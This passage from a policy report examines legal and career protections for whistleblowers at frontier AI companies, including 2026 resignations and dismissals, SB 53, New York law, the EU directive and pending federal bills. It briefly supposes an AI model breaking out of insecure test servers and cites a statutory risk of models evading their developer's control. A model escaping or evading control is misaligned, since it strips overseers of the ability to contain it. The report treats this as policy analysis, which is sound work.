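Immigration rules make the risk worse for some employees. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. If employers take three months to decide whether to hire her, she may have to leave even though one of them would have made an offer.

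People who expected to be blacklisted or shunned and kept quiet are not among the critics, so the careers of famous critics are closer to the best outcome than to the typical one. A fairer test would compare critics' job searches with those of similar colleagues who left at the same time and said nothing, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Retaliation and collusion in other industries

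Larger samples exist outside AI. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17 percent of the cases. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result. Many also said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town, to escape harassment.

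The 82 percent figure comes from fewer than 40 cases and relies on the employees' own accounts. The people studied had also exposed fraud, which does a company more immediate damage than an opinion about AI risk. Still, the report of having to change industry is directly relevant to blacklisting, and such a change would be especially hard for someone whose skills are useful to only a few companies. Money seems to persuade some people to come forward despite the harm to their careers. In healthcare, where the US government often pays whistleblowers a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent elsewhere.

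Rival employers in Silicon Valley have also coordinated on hiring before. In 2010 the US Justice Department charged Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar with agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees. Emails from a later lawsuit show Google enforcing its agreement with Apple. When Apple's Steve Jobs complained in 2007 that a Google recruiter had approached one of his engineers, Google's staffing director answered that the company would fire the recruiter within the hour. Four of the companies paid $415 million to settle claims on behalf of about 64,000 workers, without admitting wrongdoing.

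Companies that competed fiercely for customers secretly cooperated against their own staff for several years, and one of them, Google, now owns a frontier AI company. Their agreements were meant to stop them poaching each other's staff, though, and employees could still apply for jobs themselves. Each company also gained directly from keeping its engineers. A company gains much less from shutting out another company's critic, except as a warning to its own employees. The no-poaching case makes an organised blacklist plausible, but there are no comparable emails about AI critics.

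### Friends, loyalties and public attack

Critics often admire the people they criticise. "OpenAI was much more than a job for us," Korbak and colleagues wrote, adding that they were immensely proud to have been part of its team. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October 2026, called his former colleagues smart and hard-working in the same essay that warned their company was not careful enough. This creates a real conflict, because the colleagues he praised may own shares whose value his criticism could lower, and may have spent years on the work he criticised.

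Accounts of friendships that ended are harder to find at AI companies than accounts of divided loyalty, possibly because people prefer to keep them private. Tyler Shultz, who reported problems at the blood-testing company Theranos, became estranged from his grandfather, a Theranos director, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Most insiders don't have a relative on the board, as Shultz did. But OpenAI staff have a newer reason to keep their distance from a dismissed friend, because the company's security team asked to see the three researchers' private chats.

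Strangers attack critics' financial motives. In 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about Robinson's resignation, one commenter demands that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Another mocks people who speak freely once they have earned enough.

The complaint has some basis, because wealth makes it easier to speak. Axios pointed out that most researchers who had resigned from frontier companies over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. But insiders who speak early risk losing the money, and people call them hypocrites if they wait until it is safe.

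Critics receive public support too. Matias (2026) described Robinson as one of the wisest and most principled people he knew, and urged readers to take the resignation seriously. Joshua Achiam had opposed the Right to Warn letter's demand on confidential disclosures in 2024, and had left OpenAI by the time it dismissed the three researchers. He repeated that safety staff should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but said OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. Future employers give more weight to support from someone with his record than to support from a habitual critic of the company.

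### The resignations and staff dissent of 2026

Jacob Coxon announced in a post on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. The post gained more than 115 million views within about a day. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left with no Anthropic equity and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

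Coxon was mainly a public critic, although headlines called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he feared the race would push it to do so. An employer has less reason to sue over a prediction like this than over a leaked test result.

Unusually, some of Coxon's colleagues supported him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Curi reports that several current employees endorsed Coxon's concerns. When senior staff agree with a critic under their own names, other employees can do so at less risk, and a hiring manager elsewhere will find it harder to dismiss the critic as a crank.

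Robinson followed in early October with an essay in The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current testing rules, the Preparedness Framework, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model releases. He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep a single mistake from causing a disaster. A week later he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was "broken".

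OpenAI answered him mildly. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman had backed the plan. Critics who ask for more caution run less risk when their chief executives are also asking for it.

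More than 1,000 current employees of leading AI companies signed the July petition for "pacing". Staff pressure may also have changed company policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also told Curi that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards supporting some of it. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed that shift mainly to how quickly the technology was advancing.

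Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, instead urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026. A call from someone so respected makes leaving easier to explain to friends and future employers, and it may make staying harder to explain. But if the people most willing to object all leave, the companies lose the internal pressure that Curi describes, and the public loses insiders who could report a problem. Nonprofits and universities would also need the money to hire those who leave.

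Signing a petition or publishing an opinion has probably become less risky for well-known researchers. A company can hardly fire hundreds of signatories, and neither Coxon nor Robinson is known to have been sued. There is no similar sign that sharing technical details with outsiders has become less risky. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang became public between the two resignations, less than three months after the petition.

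## Legal protection, anonymous channels and legal aid

In the United States, a whistleblower's legal protection depends on what she discloses, whom she tells and whether she is an employee, contractor or outside tester. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways, and states have added their own. Most of these laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, a limit that the Right to Warn signatories complained about.

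Suppose an employee in San Francisco believes her company is testing a new model on badly secured servers and that the model could break out. As far as she knows, the company is breaking no law. She could tell her manager, a government agency, an outside safety group or a reporter. According to the House Democrats' letter that Constantin described, two OpenAI employees told executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, and the executives defended the quick pace of testing by pointing to release deadlines.

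### State law in California and New York

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law. The employee in San Francisco has no such belief, so the statute would not protect her even if she spoke privately to her manager. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the statute also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour.

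SB 53, the AI safety law that California adopted in September 2025, protects employees who warn about some dangers even when no law has been broken. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

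A breakout is the kind of event the statute covers, but its cost is hard to predict. An employee may think it would probably cost a few million dollars to clean up, with a 2 percent chance of damage above $1 billion. The statute sets no percentage at which a risk becomes "material", so her lawyer could not tell her confidently whether it protected her. LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage people from reporting.

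Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents have this protection. That probably includes a security engineer but not a product designer who happened to see the servers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of protected employees.

SB 53 may help her more by requiring large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. Rushing promised safety tests, an example Jacob Hilton gave in 2024, can now violate state law, and employees in any job may report it to the government. The employee in San Francisco should therefore check whether her company's framework promises to isolate its tests. If it does, she can report a failure to isolate them without having to predict 50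 casualties.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, less than three days of the average OpenAI employee's stock pay. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule partly solves the problem of pretext, because a company that found a real breach of the information rules would still have to show that it would have fired her for that breach alone.

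New York protects employees who reasonably believe that a practice poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. Serious harm to one person can be enough, and contractors are covered. Only a few states have such a rule, according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at frontier companies. Employees in New York normally have to raise the concern with their employer before going to an agency, unless the danger is imminent and serious.

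The table shows whether each law would protect her if the company had broken no law and she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific.

| Whom she tells | California's general law | SB 53 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | No | Only if she has a safety role and the risk is catastrophic | Yes |
| A government agency | No | On the same conditions, if she tells the state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, usually after she has told her employer |
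| An outside safety group | No | No | No |
| A reporter | No | No | No |

### Securities law, blacklisting and European rules

When a company lists its shares, its employees gain protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders. An insecure test could be evidence of fraud if the company had told investors that its tests were secure, but it is not fraud in itself. The Act does not protect employees for disclosures to the press. In 2011 a federal appeals court whose rulings bind California's federal courts held that Boeing could dismiss two auditors who had talked to a newspaper.

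Courts and agencies can also read such laws narrowly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010. Employees of private companies can already report securities violations to the SEC, as OpenAI's whistleblowers did in 2024, and may receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million.

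California makes it a crime to use false statements to keep a former employee from getting work, and the victim can also sue for three times her losses. But a former employer may truthfully say why it dismissed her if another company asks. "We fired her for mishandling sensitive information" would be lawful if true, however much damage it did. California's general whistleblower law forbids a new employer from punishing an employee for a protected disclosure in an earlier job, but it is less clear that this helps an applicant who is never hired.

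European law can protect even whistleblowers who go to the press. Under the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, a person may go public if the authorities fail to act on her report in time, or at once if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent danger. The directive covers contractors and job applicants, and forbids retaliation against a whistleblower's relatives who work in the same field. LawAI thinks California's lack of a rule protecting relatives matters in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

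From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act itself. Like California's general law, the directive covers breaches rather than dangers. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure, so a badly secured test may well be a breach. The directive could matter a great deal to employees in Paris or Dublin, but their colleague in San Francisco would struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

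### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report any security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system.

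The bill would protect the employee in San Francisco if she told her manager, a regulator or a member of Congress, but not if she told an outside safety group or a reporter. If her company retaliated, she would file a complaint with the Labor Department, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration. The bill also explicitly bans blacklisting.

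The bill's supporters have found several gaps in it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about a failure to respond appropriately, because those words would require a whistleblower to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. A company could then defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and to protect employees from retaliation that affects their immigration status.

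The bill also does not settle whether double back pay includes equity. For a researcher with a $400,000 salary and $1.5 million a year in stock who is out of work for a year after an illegal dismissal, double back pay would be $800,000 if only salary counts and $3.8 million if stock counts too. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) proposes a sentence that would expressly make taking back equity a form of retaliation. That would address the threat Daniel Kokotajlo faced much more directly than the current text does.

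They also object that the bill cancels a restrictive contract only after someone has spoken out. They want a rule for AI like the one OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked in 2024, which lets the SEC penalise a company merely for imposing such a contract. One case under that rule brought an $18 million penalty in the 2024 fiscal year. A government audit in March 2026 found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

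None of the federal proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026. In July, PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed Grassley's bill as in committee. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed to bring its own to the floor, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). On 18 September, the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text. There is no public confirmation that it includes the whistleblower amendment.

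The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that two House members released for comment on 4 June, also contains whistleblower protections, but it would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft and introduced in the House in July, would require audits and transparency reports. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

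Whistleblowers could lose more than they gain if Congress overrides state law. An employee can now report a company for violating its safety framework because SB 53 makes the framework binding. If Congress suspended that duty without replacing it, there would be no violation to report. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition therefore asked for federal protection in addition to the state laws, "never instead of" them.

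### Should the law protect disclosures to safety groups?

After OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups. He thought such disclosure "probably shouldn't be" protected, Nolan reported, but added that this did not make the dismissals right. A year earlier, Bullock and Arnold (2025) had argued for the federal whistleblower bill in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*.

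There are good reasons for his view. The law does not define "safety group", so an employee could use the term for a few friends or a competitor's research partner. A private group may also lack a regulator's legal duties and its power to compel a company to answer. And once an outsider has seen a trade secret, a court cannot undo the disclosure.

Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) argue for outside scrutiny in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Sam Altman had called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea", and OpenAI's president then signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Within days, OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers, including Korbak, METR's point of contact. Turner, Scorah and Koch argue that under voluntary rules a company "shares only what it wants and hides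 the rest", noting that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

This is a strong argument for giving evaluators access that a company cannot withdraw when the results are embarrassing, but a weaker one for letting each employee decide what to send them. A law could require access for approved evaluators and protect employees who answer their questions, without protecting disclosures to whatever group an employee trusts. Such a law might well have helped Korbak, if OpenAI did dismiss him over his contact with METR, but it would not have settled what Balesni could send to people at other companies.

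Evaluators need protection as well. An evaluator at an independent testing organisation may find that a company has reported only its favourable results, but even the federal bill would probably not cover her, because she is not the company's employee or contractor. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This second proposal is similar to the fourth demand of the Right to Warn letter, and it raises the same question of who decides that a channel has failed.

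### Anonymous channels and the problem of six suspects

SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month and inform the board every quarter. A company can update someone without knowing her name through a web portal, where she uses a case number and password to read replies and answer questions. The quarterly report to the board is probably the most useful part because it makes complaints harder for a manager to bury.

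Anonymity offers little protection when few people know the reported fact. If only six people know that the servers are insecure, an anonymous report leaves six suspects. Suppose one of them has complained about security before, and managers think she is five times as likely to have written the report as each of the others. They would then see a 50% chance that she wrote it. If she didn't, she may suffer for a colleague's report. The writer could leave out details that only those six people know, but investigators would then have less to check.

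Computer records can narrow the list further by showing who opened a document shortly before the report. A personal phone is safer than a company laptop, though OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their phones.

An anonymous whistleblower may find it harder to win a retaliation case, because she generally has to show that the company knew or suspected she had made the report. Under SB 53, an employee may use an anonymous reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law's retaliation provision protects her only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. If her name leaks and a court finds her fear sincere but poorly founded, she has no claim under that provision, even though she used the channel properly.

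### Company policies and outside help

In July 2025 OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign. When a policy is public, an outside lawyer can look for gaps before an employee relies on it, and a job applicant can compare employers.

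Platformer reported that OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline by June 2024. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company against a whistleblower's claim. Companies have reason to involve their lawyers, who know which reports create legal duties, but could avoid the conflict by sending reports to an outside firm that answers to the independent directors. Anthropic was preparing to release its own whistleblowing policy when Transformer published its article, and Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, was glad that no regulator or scandal had forced it to.

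Outside help is most useful before an employee discloses anything. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes Third Opinion, an AIWI service that anonymously connects insiders with independent experts. The employee in San Francisco could ask how engineers normally isolate a certain kind of model, without naming her company or describing its servers. She would then avoid a needless dispute if her company's setup is normal, or have better grounds for a "reasonable belief" if it isn't.

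Psst, a nonprofit that Scorah co-founded, helps insiders who are afraid to come forward alone. They can leave information in an encrypted digital safe, and Psst's lawyers look for others who have deposited similar concerns. People who come forward together are harder to discredit than one person, though a match may take a long time if only a few people at a company know the information. The Signals Network offers whistleblowers legal and psychological support, help with security and sometimes temporary housing. There appear to be no public figures on how many insiders at frontier companies have used any of these services.

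An employee who needs legal advice can normally show her own lawyer confidential material, but she cannot safely show it to a safety group. A 2016 federal law also gives her immunity if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so a lawyer's first useful task may be to check whether the danger involves a violation.

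Free legal advice does not replace lost pay. An employee on a work visa might also have to leave the country long before the end of the 180 days that the federal bill gives the Labor Department. Even if a fund paid her living costs, she would still need another employer to hire her quickly.
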